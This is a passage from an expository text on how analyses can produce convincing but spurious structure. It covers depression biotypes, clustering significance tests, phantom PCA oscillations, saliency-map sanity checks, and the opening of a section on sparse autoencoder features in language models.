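Dinga and colleagues then checked the correlations by shuffling the symptoms among the patients, which paired each scan with someone else's symptoms, and repeating both the selection of connections and the correlation analysis. Over 1,999 shuffles, correlations as high as the real ones were common (p = 0.64 and 0.99). The conventional test, which ignores the selection of connections, had given p-values below 0.0001. With only 187 patients, and 150 selected connections and 17 symptoms to weight, the analysis could nearly always find a combination that fitted.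 When the team chose the weights using nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

To test whether the groups were real, they drew 187 random points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian (bell curve) with the same spread and correlation as the patients' scores. They clustered these points in the same way, recorded the best index values, and repeated the process many times. The patients' data did not score significantly better than these simulated data sets, which had no groups. About 45 per cent of the simulated sets scored at least as well as the patients' data on the Calinski-Harabasz index (p = 0.45), and about 19 per cent did on the silhouette index (p = 0.19). Leaving out a single patient before the selection step could also change the groups noticeably.

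This is strong evidence that the procedure can produce impressive biotypes from data that have no groups, but much weaker evidence that biotypes don't exist. Dinga and colleagues clustered connectivity scores that did not predict symptoms in other patients, so real subtypes were unlikely to appear. Their Dutch patients also differed from the original ones, who had active depression that had resisted treatment. A quarter of the Dutch patients had only an anxiety disorder, and 30 per cent were not depressed at the time of the scan. Drysdale and colleagues had not tested their four groups against a single Gaussian.

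The original team responded by reanalysing its 220 patients with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes it harder to fit noise (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*). According to Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020), in *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression*, this raised the typical correlation in patients left out of the fitting from about 0 to 0.85. The team also suggested that the Dutch patients were too mildly ill and too varied. Mihalik and colleagues suspected that the method mattered more. Without regularisation, even shuffled data typically gave correlations around 0.99, so a genuine link would have been very hard to detect.

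The 0.85 figure supports a link between connectivity and symptoms, but as Dinga and colleagues replied, it doesn't show that the original scores or the four groups can be reproduced. The response to magnetic stimulation isn't conclusive either, because, as Mihalik and colleagues point out, even unstable groups may respond differently if connectivity is related to treatment response. Similarly, in the bell-curve example, anything that rises with the number will differ between the two halves.

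The original team later analysed 328 patients scanned at a single site, some of them from the first study. Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, found three dimensions linking connectivity to symptoms, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.47 in patients left out of the fitting. These are well below 0.85, though clearly above zero. The team again reported four subtypes with different responses to magnetic stimulation. They tested the clustering by comparing it with results from shuffled symptoms. Shuffling breaks the link between brain and symptoms, so the comparison can show that the result depends on that link, but not whether patients form separate groups or vary continuously.

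Other teams have reported different numbers of subtypes. Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, found three among 67 patients. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three in each of two data sets, and *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six. These studies used different measurements and methods, so their counts need not agree. In the study that reported six, clustering a random half of the data gave similar profiles, but this is not enough to establish separate groups, because cutting a single bell curve in the middle also produces highly repeatable groups.

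Dinga and colleagues argue that the continuous scores may be more useful than biotypes anyway. If two neighbouring biotypes have response rates of 80 and 20 per cent, a tiny change in a patient's score could move the predicted rate from one to the other, whereas a prediction from the score itself would change gradually.

### Testing the number of groups

*M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) builds the comparison with a single Gaussian into consensus clustering, a method that medical researchers often use to group patients by gene activity. Consensus clustering repeatedly clusters random subsets of the patients and records how often each pair of patients ends up together. If the groups are stable, most pairs are together nearly always or nearly never. The score is the share of pairs that are together in 10 to 90 per cent of the subsets containing both, so a lower score is better.

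John and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with one group. The score kept improving as the number of groups increased, so it was best at ten, the largest number they tried. A related method gave two as the best number for the same data. Both methods have a built-in bias toward particular numbers of groups that is unrelated to the patients.

Their correction, M3C, works in three steps:

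1. The program generates 100 artificial data sets from a single Gaussian with the same correlations between genes as the real data.
2. It runs the whole consensus clustering on each of them, for every number of groups under consideration.
3. For each number of groups, it counts how many artificial data sets score at least as well as the real one, adds 1, and divides by 101 to get a p-value. If three do as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

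A further calculation, which fits a smooth curve to the artificial scores, estimates p-values too small for 100 simulations to measure.

The team applied M3C to seven published data sets and found no significant evidence of groups in two of them. One came from a study of lupus, an autoimmune disease, that had reported seven subtypes. Its lowest p-value for any number of groups was 0.15. The other came from breast cancer, also with seven reported subtypes, and its lowest p-value was 0.27. M3C found evidence of structure in the other five, but its number of groups matched the published number in only one.

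M3C's null model is a single Gaussian, so a small p-value means only that the data don't look like one, which might also be true of a single lopsided population. M3C doesn't formally test whether four groups fit better than five, and John and colleagues warn that a significant result may not reappear in new patients. They also apply the 5 per cent threshold separately to each number of groups, so the chance that at least one passes by luck can exceed 5 per cent. They checked for false alarms on a simulated data set with one group, and M3C correctly found no evidence of more than one, but a single test is little evidence of how often it errs.

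### Testing the difference between groups

Chen and Witten address the false p-values that follow k-means with a selective inference method, which accounts for the clustering when it calculates the p-value. An ordinary test compares the observed gap between two group averages with all the gaps that chance could produce, while the selective test compares it only with gaps that would have led k-means to the same groups.

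The program moves the two groups together or apart along the line between their centres and works out at which distances k-means would make the same assignments at each of its steps. In one simulated example, the centres were 4.37 apart, and k-means would have returned the same groups at any distance above 3.59. The p-value is the probability that the distance would be at least 4.37, given that it is above 3.59 and assuming no true difference.

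In the bell-curve example, some numbers lie right next to the cut on both sides, so some would change groups if the halves moved even slightly closer together. K-means could therefore have produced exactly these halves only with a gap of almost 1.6 or more, and 1.6 is ordinary among such gaps. If the data instead formed two well separated clumps, they could move much closer together before any number changed groups, so the observed gap would be surprisingly large.

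The guarantee is exact if the measurements follow Gaussian distributions, the items are independent, and the analyst knows the size of the noise and how the measurements correlate. A test at the 5 per cent level then gives a false positive at most 5 per cent of the time among the comparisons that the clustering leads people to make. The error rate stayed under control in simulations, which used 3,000 data sets for each of several numbers of measurements, even when the program had to estimate the noise. Chen and Gao extended the method to single measurements and to hierarchical clustering as well as k-means.

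Real data fit the assumptions less well. Chen and Witten used k-means to divide 1,000 memory T cells, a single type of immune cell, into five groups by gene activity. Ordinary tests gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for all ten pairs of groups. The selective p-values were much better, ranging from 0.002 to 0.43, but three of the ten were below 0.05, when perhaps one or none would be expected if the cells were uniform. The memory T cells may contain some real variety, or the Gaussian assumption may have failed, as it often does for gene counts. In a second sample, of five known cell types, all ten selective p-values were 0.0004 or lower, so the method can detect real differences.

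The method requires k-means to give the same assignments at every step, although the researcher uses only the final groups. Chen and Witten expect this extra condition to make the test less likely to detect real differences.

### Testing which genes differ

To find the genes that distinguish one cell type from another, biologists typically cluster cells by gene activity and then test each gene for a difference between the clusters. This is double dipping, because it uses the same data to form the clusters and to test for differences between them. Seurat, a widely used program for this work, prints a warning about the resulting p-values.

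*ClusterDE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a negative control for the whole procedure. The program generates an artificial data set with the same number of cells and the same genes as the real one. Each gene has the same average, variability and correlations with other genes, but all the cells belong to one type. The program then divides each data set into two clusters and scores every gene by how strongly it differs between them. It subtracts each gene's score in the artificial data from its score in the real data.

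A gene that doesn't truly differ should be equally likely to get a positive or a negative score, so the negative scores show how many of the positive ones are probably false. If 100 genes score above 5 and 5 score below −5, about 5 of the 100 are probably mistakes. The program sets its threshold to keep this proportion, the false discovery rate, below a chosen level such as 5 per cent.

Song and colleagues simulated cells of one type, so that any gene reported as different was an error, and tried five statistical tests. The standard Seurat procedure had a false discovery rate of 100 per cent with all five. ClusterDE kept the rate below the 5 per cent target with three of the tests, but the rate reached 28 and 16 per cent with the other two. The team also ran five tests on each of five real data sets, which each contained cells from a single pure line. ClusterDE reported no differing genes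 in 22 of the 25 cases, and none with the Wilcoxon test, which became its default. Other methods reported thousands, often more than half of all the genes.

The result depends on how realistic the artificial cells are. Two earlier methods that split the data to avoid double dipping had performed well in simulations where genes varied independently, but they failed when the genes were correlated, as they are in real cells. Shuffling each gene's values among the cells would remove these correlations and make a poor comparison. ClusterDE preserves the correlations, and users can inspect the artificial data to check whether they plausibly resemble a single cell type.

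### Why smooth data turn into waves

Principal component analysis, or PCA, summarises many measurements with a few new ones. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first component as the direction in which the data vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. For people's heights and weights, measured on a common scale, the first component would be roughly overall size, and the second would be how heavy a person is for their height.

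PCA uses only the variances of the measurements and the correlations between them, so data sets that share these have the same components even if they differ in other ways. Dyer and Kording show this with three sets of points that have identical components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a drawing of a dinosaur.

Neuroscientists often apply PCA to signals recorded over time, which gives each component a curve showing how it changes during the recording. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), the subject of Dyer and Kording's commentary, showed that these curves can oscillate even when the signals do not. Smoothness in the signals is enough to cause this, as is the same brief event occurring at slightly different times.

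Suppose that 100 signals wander slowly and at random for ten seconds. A gradual rise or fall over the whole recording describes part of nearly every signal, so it becomes the first curve that principal component analysis finds. The second curve must be uncorrelated with the first and capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. Smooth signals contain little fast variation, so the second curve is the slowest one that meets this condition, which is high at both ends and low in the middle, or the reverse. The third changes direction twice. The analysis continues to produce progressively faster waves, even though none of the signals has a rhythm.

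This holds generally when the correlation between two points depends only on the distance between them. The components are then close to the sine and cosine waves of Fourier analysis, which describes any signal as a sum of such waves. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives the same connection for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistical properties are the same everywhere. In photographs, where neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, PCA produces waves across space.

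Differences in timing produce waves in another way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses the example of many neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped pulse, z(t). If neuron i responds with strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its activity is approximately

yᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

where z′(t) is the slope of the pulse. The slope is positive while the pulse rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. Without the shifts, PCA would return one component, the pulse itself. With them, it also returns a curve like the slope, and larger shifts add a third curve with another turn. The second and third components of some real recordings in the same paper had these shapes. Its authors considered them probable artefacts, because the neurons came from different sessions and the animals' responses did not start at exactly the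 same moment each time.

Some methods are even more likely to suggest a rhythm. For example, neuroscientists use jPCA to look for rotating patterns in brain activity, but Dyer and Kording note that it can find rotations in data that have none.

### The random walk

Mathematicians can calculate exactly what PCA will return for a random walk, a signal in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) covers the case of many such signals at once, with far more signals than time steps.

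Subtracting each value from the next recovers the random steps, which have no pattern. The table of numbers that describes this subtraction, multiplied by its own mirror image, has 2s along the diagonal and −1s on either side of it. When the number of steps, n, is large, the natural patterns of this table are waves. The wave that makes k half-cycles over the recording has the value

2[1 − cos(πk/n)] ≈ π²k²/n²

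A random walk adds up the steps instead of subtracting neighbouring values, so the variance of each wave is the inverse, n²/(π²k²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the total variance is n²/6, and component k has a share of

6/(π²k²)

The first component therefore accounts for 61 per cent of the variance, the second for 15 per cent and the third for 7 per cent. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's text gives roughly 80 per cent for the first two together, but their formula gives 76.) Component k follows the curve cos(πkt/n), so the first completes half a cycle during the recording, the second a full cycle and the third one and a half. In a simulation with 1,000 steps and 10,000 signals, the curves closely matched these predictions.

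Every signal is random and unrelated to the others, but a plot of the second component against the first forms a neat U-shaped curve. A reader could easily mistake this curve for evidence of a system that moves from one state to another through a turning point. The first two components also account for a large share of the variance, which would seem to confirm that the system is simple.

Researchers have used such plots to study how neural networks learn. A network's weights change at every step of training, so training traces a path through a space with one dimension per weight. Earlier work had found that most of the variance along such paths lies in the first two components. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined ResNet-50, an image recognition network with about 25 million weights, and a simpler model. In both, the distribution of variance across the components resembled that of a random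 walk with a steady drift. Training isn't a random walk, since the network improves, but a smooth path in two components isn't evidence that the learning process is simple.

### Telling a phantom wave from a real oscillation

Analysing a shorter part of the recording can help a researcher tell a real oscillation from one produced by a random walk. For a random walk, the period of component k is 2n/k, where n is the length of the recording. The second component therefore has a period of ten seconds in a ten-second recording, but five seconds if the researcher analyses only the first half. A real oscillation with a period of two seconds keeps that period in both analyses.

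This check doesn't work for waves that come from differences in timing, because their width depends on the width of the original pulse. Researchers can instead line up the responses before running PCA, or record all the neurons at once so that a late response is late for every neuron. A wave that came from timing differences should then shrink or disappear.

It is also worth checking the frequency spectra of the original signals. A real oscillation usually produces a peak at its own frequency, whereas the strength of a random walk falls steadily as the frequency rises. Noise can hide a weak rhythm in each signal, so averaging the spectra of many signals may help.

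Finally, the researcher can run PCA on simulated signals that are as long and as smooth as the real ones but have no rhythm, to see how much variance each wave should account for by chance. Shuffling the time points would not work, because it destroys the smoothness that produces the waves. In a ten-second random walk, the wave with a two-second period is component 10, and its expected share of the variance is 6/(100π²), or about 0.6 per cent. If a wave with that period accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in the real recording, a random walk is a very poor explanation for it.

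## Why can a heat map look right for a model that has learned nothing?

A heat map, also called a saliency map, colours each part of an input by its supposed importance to a model's output. Some methods produce almost the same map for a trained neural network as for one whose weights are all random. Even with random weights, the map can still outline the bird in a photograph, because the outline comes from the photograph itself. If the network labels the photograph "bird", it then seems to have used the right part of the picture. Similarly, the waves that principal component analysis finds in random data come from the smoothness of the signals.

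### How the methods work

An image classifier calculates a score for each class it knows, such as "bird". Let f(x) be the score for one class and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when somebody changes that pixel slightly:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Another method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the score:

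Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Integrated gradients compares the image with a baseline x′, usually a black image. The program moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values for all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

Suppose a model calculates the score f = 3x₁ − 2x₂. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 4, the score is −5. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂, whatever their values. Gradient times input gives 3 and −8, and so does integrated gradients if both baseline values are 0. If the baseline for x₁ is 1 instead, integrated gradients gives 0 for x₁, because x₁ doesn't differ from its baseline.

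To calculate a gradient, a program works backward through the network from the class score, multiplying by the weights on the way. Guided Backpropagation does the same, but changes any negative value to zero at each ReLU, the common kind of unit that outputs zero when its sum is negative. For positive inputs, two such units can calculate the same score as before:

f = ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(2x₂)

The gradient is still 3 and −2. The second unit lowers the score, so the value passed back to it is −1. Guided Backpropagation replaces that −1 with 0, so it returns 3 and 0. The map is cleaner, but it no longer shows that x₂ affects the score.

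GradCAM is for convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers showing where it responded. GradCAM takes the grids Aₖ from the last convolutional layer, averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get one number aₖ, and combines them:

H = max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ)

If two grids have average gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, a place where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A place where their values are 1 and 5 gets 0, because the sum is −0.5 and negative sums are set to 0. GradCAM then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image. Guided GradCAM multiplies the result by the Guided Backpropagation map to make it sharper.

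*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts that researchers at first compared these methods mainly by looking at the maps. They considered a method an improvement if it turned a speckled map into a clear one.

### The randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that a map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested this in two ways.

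For the first test they replaced trained weights with random ones in Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and in smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. In the cascading version they worked from the output down to the input, randomising more of the network at each step, and compared the heat map with the original each time. This took 17 steps for Inception. In the other version they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest as trained.

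For the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained networks until they got more than 95 per cent of these labels right. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and on new images these networks did no better than guessing. The researchers then compared the heat maps for these networks with those for networks trained on the correct labels.

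"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of two maps with a rank correlation, which is high if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. It calculated this correlation both with and without the signs of the values. It also used structural similarity, which compares the maps patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. All these measures were close to zero between a gradient map and random noise.

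The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. For a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps were virtually indistinguishable from those of a completely random network. Shuffling the labels did change the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of the digit as important and would have seemed reasonable to someone who didn't know about the shuffling.

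In maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

### Where the picture comes from

The two-input model shows how a map can look similar even when its signs are wrong. Suppose random weights of −1 and 2 replace the trained 3 and −2. Gradient times input then gives −1 and 8 instead of 3 and −8. Both signs are wrong, but the second value is still much larger in size, partly because x₂ is four times x₁. A picture that colours pixels by size alone would highlight the second input with either set of weights.

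The effect is strongest where the input is zero, because zero times any gradient is zero. The digit images have a black background with value 0, so the background stays blank and the digit appears whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by showing that the images remained recognisable when multiplied by random numbers instead of gradients.

Using different colours for positive and negative values helps only a little. The signs show which pixels count for the class and which count against it, so a map with random signs is useless for that purpose. A viewer can easily recognise a bird in such a map but usually doesn't know what sign each pixel should have.

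Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by the input, so its pictures need another explanation. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that they look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no trained model at all. They worked out why for a very small network, which applies one filter of 3 × 3 weights to the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then

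∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ a · w

where the sum runs over the nine units around the pixel, w is a weight of the filter, and a is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly coloured patch of sky, neighbouring pixels have the same units on and so the same gradient. At the edge of a wing the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens with random weights too. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to deep networks. However, they cite separate theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, which found that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

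### Is the method at fault, or the task?

Integrated gradients is the easiest method to defend, because it passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of its values. Two of the method's inventors showed this, as Binder, Weber and colleagues report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), and Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations are consistent with it. The values therefore depend on the weights, and the mistake is to display or judge them without their signs.

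Yona and Greenfeld (2021) offer a less obvious defence of Guided Backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They accept that nobody should explain a model with a map that doesn't depend on it, but argue that the original experiments don't show that Guided Backpropagation has this fault, because the choice of images may have made the maps similar. A digit image contains nothing but a digit, and a typical ImageNet photograph has one object in the middle. A random network preserves much of what is in an image, so even a good method might highlight the digit for it. A good method should also highlight the digit for the trained network, so the two maps would agree even if the method took full account of the weights.

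Yona and Greenfeld therefore made tasks in which the trained network should use only part of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. They also placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the correct label. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the tasks with two objects it highlighted the relevant one, as did the plain gradient.

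The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore what a network has learned. This doesn't help a user who has one ordinary photograph of a bird, since its map would look much the same for a random network. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the test may be too weak to choose between them.

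Binder and colleagues object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. A method that produced pure noise would score almost perfectly, because two unrelated noise maps have no similarity. Gradient maps of deep networks are rather noisy, which may be part of why they score so well.

They also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the trained lower layers ignore a lake in the background, the layers above cannot respond to it. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential after the weights above them are randomised. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the first group a positive total effect. By their formula, the second group's effect exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. Some networks also have connections that skip a layer, so randomising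 that layer changes the output only a little.

This explains why maps stay similar in the early steps of the cascade. It doesn't explain the Guided Backpropagation maps at the end, when no trained layers are left. Binder and colleagues don't dispute the basic idea of the test but recommend using it only to decide whether a map responds to randomisation at all. Some researchers have accepted this. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, cites these shortcomings and uses the test only as a complementary check.

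The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients on three networks that draw boxes around objects. They scored by eye how much the maps changed in 15 cases. Both methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, but on the older Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation 1. They concluded that success depends more on the model than on the method. They also explain Guided Backpropagation's score on EfficientDet-D0. This detector has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing to modify and returns roughly the plain gradient.

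### Tests with known relevant pixels

A map that changes with the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, researchers need images in which they know which pixels matter. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" A good map for that question should highlight only the sphere, because the other objects are irrelevant. They trained a network that answered 98.2 per cent of nearly 40,000 such questions correctly, and measured what share of each map's total importance fell on the right object.

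| Method | When weights become random (Adebayo and colleagues) | Average share on the right object (Arras and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | 0.49 |
| Gradient times input | Shape stays, signs change | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | Shape stays, signs change | 0.71 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map barely changes | 0.58 |
| Guided GradCAM | Map barely changes | 0.58 |
| GradCAM | Map changes | 0.09 |

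Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did best, with 0.85. It passes the network's output score backward through the layers and divides it among the units in proportion to their contributions. GradCAM did very badly and Guided Backpropagation did well, which Arras and colleagues call "exactly the opposite" of the earlier results.

The two results are compatible. An edge detector would have highlighted every object, but Guided Backpropagation put 0.72 of its importance on objects, including 0.58 on the right one. Its maps for these scenes must have depended on what the network did with the question, which supports Yona and Greenfeld. GradCAM scored low partly because its maps are coarse and spill over the edges of small objects. On a second measure, the fraction of the most important pixels that lie on the object, GradCAM scored 0.55 for large objects, the same as the plain gradient.

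The scores probably overstate how well the methods work, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings to do well on these same questions. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a grey baseline but 0.27 with the usual black one, and someone without the correct answers would not have known which to use. Samek, a co-author, also helped invent LRP, the winning method.

A more basic problem is that these tests record where the relevant information is, not which pixels the network used. Arras and colleagues acknowledge that a network might recognise a shape from its shadow. A faithful map would then score lower for highlighting the shadow. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) reduces the risk of such shortcuts by placing shapes on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?* and using different backgrounds for training and testing.

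A background can help a network even if it contains no information about the answer. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) discusses "suppressor" pixels, which a network can use to remove noise. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. The model uses x₂ even though x₂ by itself contains no information about the signal. Whether a map should highlight x₂ depends on whether the user wants to know about the data or about the model.

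One way to find out what a model uses is to build it by hand. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that known answers from artificial data are trustworthy only with models built this way. The other way is to change parts of the image and observe the model's response. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a collection of artificial birds made for this purpose, with separate beaks, wings and other parts.

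### Which methods pass now?

Researchers still use the randomisation tests, but the result can depend on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares maps for a medical image network before and after full randomisation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same proportions. Integrated gradients changed most, with a similarity of 0.63. The network's built-in map appeared to fail clearly, with a similarity of 0.96, yet only 11 per cent of the most important tenth of the image patches were the same in both maps, and chance alone would give 10. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, a map with the values 10 and 11 and one with 11 and 10 have a similarity above 0.99, though the more important pixel is different in each.

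The maps from two other methods, attention rollout and RISE, hardly changed by the cosine measure, though the order of their patches did. Attention rollout traces how a network combines information from different patches, while RISE covers random parts of the image and measures how the score changes. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each present a newer kind of map for networks that process images as patches. Randomising the weights greatly altered both kinds.

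Sometimes the calculation depends on the weights, but this is not visible in the final heat map. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) introduces a way to compare the routes by which methods such as LRP pass importance back through a network. The routes differed between trained and randomised networks even where the maps looked alike.

The most useful recent advance in integrated gradients is a change of baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets zero importance because its difference from the baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero, so the method cannot mark a crow's black feathers as important. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, instead averaged integrated gradients over several baselines of random noise. They compared 15 methods on three sets of images and two networks, using nine measures, such as how quickly the score falls as the pixels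 marked as important are deleted. The averaged version came first on seven measures and second on the other two.

The same study tested methods that need much more computation, which use an image generator to create a baseline for each photograph and a curved path between the two. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the curved paths with straight lines and swapped the baselines between photographs. Neither change made the maps consistently worse, and swapping the baselines improved the deletion scores throughout. The gains that others had credited to the generator therefore seem to come mostly from no longer using a black baseline.

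*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the user's task.

### Why a map may not predict the effect of a change

People often want to know what would happen if an input changed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a diagnosis depends on a watermark on the X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods cannot reliably answer such questions. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input to different combinations of the others. It also includes Kavak and Wachinger's averaged version.

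The methods in this family share two properties, completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, the method treats each input separately.

The problem appears even in a model with one input. Suppose the input is income, with a baseline of 0, and an applicant has an income of 1. In model A, the score equals the income. In model B, the score rises from 0 to 2 at an income of 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 at an income of 1. Both scores go from 0 at the baseline to 1 for this applicant, so any method that satisfies completeness must give income an importance of 1 in both models, even though a higher income would raise the applicant's score in model A and lower it in model B.

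Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any input and any two kinds of behaviour nearby, provided the models can be flexible enough, as neural networks can. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the importance value whether an increase would help. Let p be the rule's worst success rate among models where it would help, and q its worst among models where it wouldn't. The theorem says that

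p + q ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves exactly 1, with 0.5 for each. The result concerns the worst case, so the methods may still work well on the networks people actually train. It also doesn't apply if the user knows the model is simple, for example linear.

The researchers therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and used each explanation method to predict whether slightly raising an input would raise the output, and whether a small change to the input would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient and similar local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images, where each pixel counted as an input, every method did about as well as guessing. The gradient is guaranteed to show whether an input affects the output only if the change is small enough.

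Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether changing a pixel by up to 5 per cent can alter the output by more than 1 per cent. By their formula, five randomly chosen changes detect such an effect at least 92 per cent of the time and never give a false positive. The number of runs needed rises steeply when pixels can act together, reaching about 20,000 for a watermark of ten pixels.

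## Do readable features show what a language model computes?

Heat maps deal with a model's inputs. To find out what happens between input and output, researchers try to divide the model's internal activity into parts that people can name. With language models they often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a sum of a few items, called features, from a long learned list. Many features get convincing labels, but features with similarly good labels also turn up in untrained networks.

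### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, one per unit. Pythia-70M, a small model, has 512 units in each layer's list. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from one possible reason, that a network may need to represent more things than it has units. It could do so by giving each thing its own direction, which is a pattern across all the units, and adding up the patterns of the few things present at any moment.

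If x is the activity at one token, the assumption is that

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where each f is a direction, m is much larger than the number of units, and nearly all the strengths a are zero. Nobody knows the directions or the strengths, so the sparse autoencoder has to learn them. Its encoder calculates a strength zⱼ for every feature on the list and sets negative values to zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results:

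x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the original activity and the rebuilt version. The second is a penalty that encourages the autoencoder to use few features, and the analyst chooses its weight, λ. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest strengths at each token.

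Suppose a layer has two units, and their activity on a text about French law is (3, 4). The list includes a "French" feature with direction (1, 0), a "law" feature with direction (0, 1) and a "French law" feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activity exactly as 3 × French + 4 × law, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × French law, with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature even if later layers use French and law separately, because the objective doesn't depend on what the features mean or how the model uses them.

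### How features get their labels

A model can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model label them. They run a large collection of text through the model under study and save the passages in which each feature is most active. The labelling model reads these passages and writes a short label for the feature. A language model then receives only the label and some other passages, and predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

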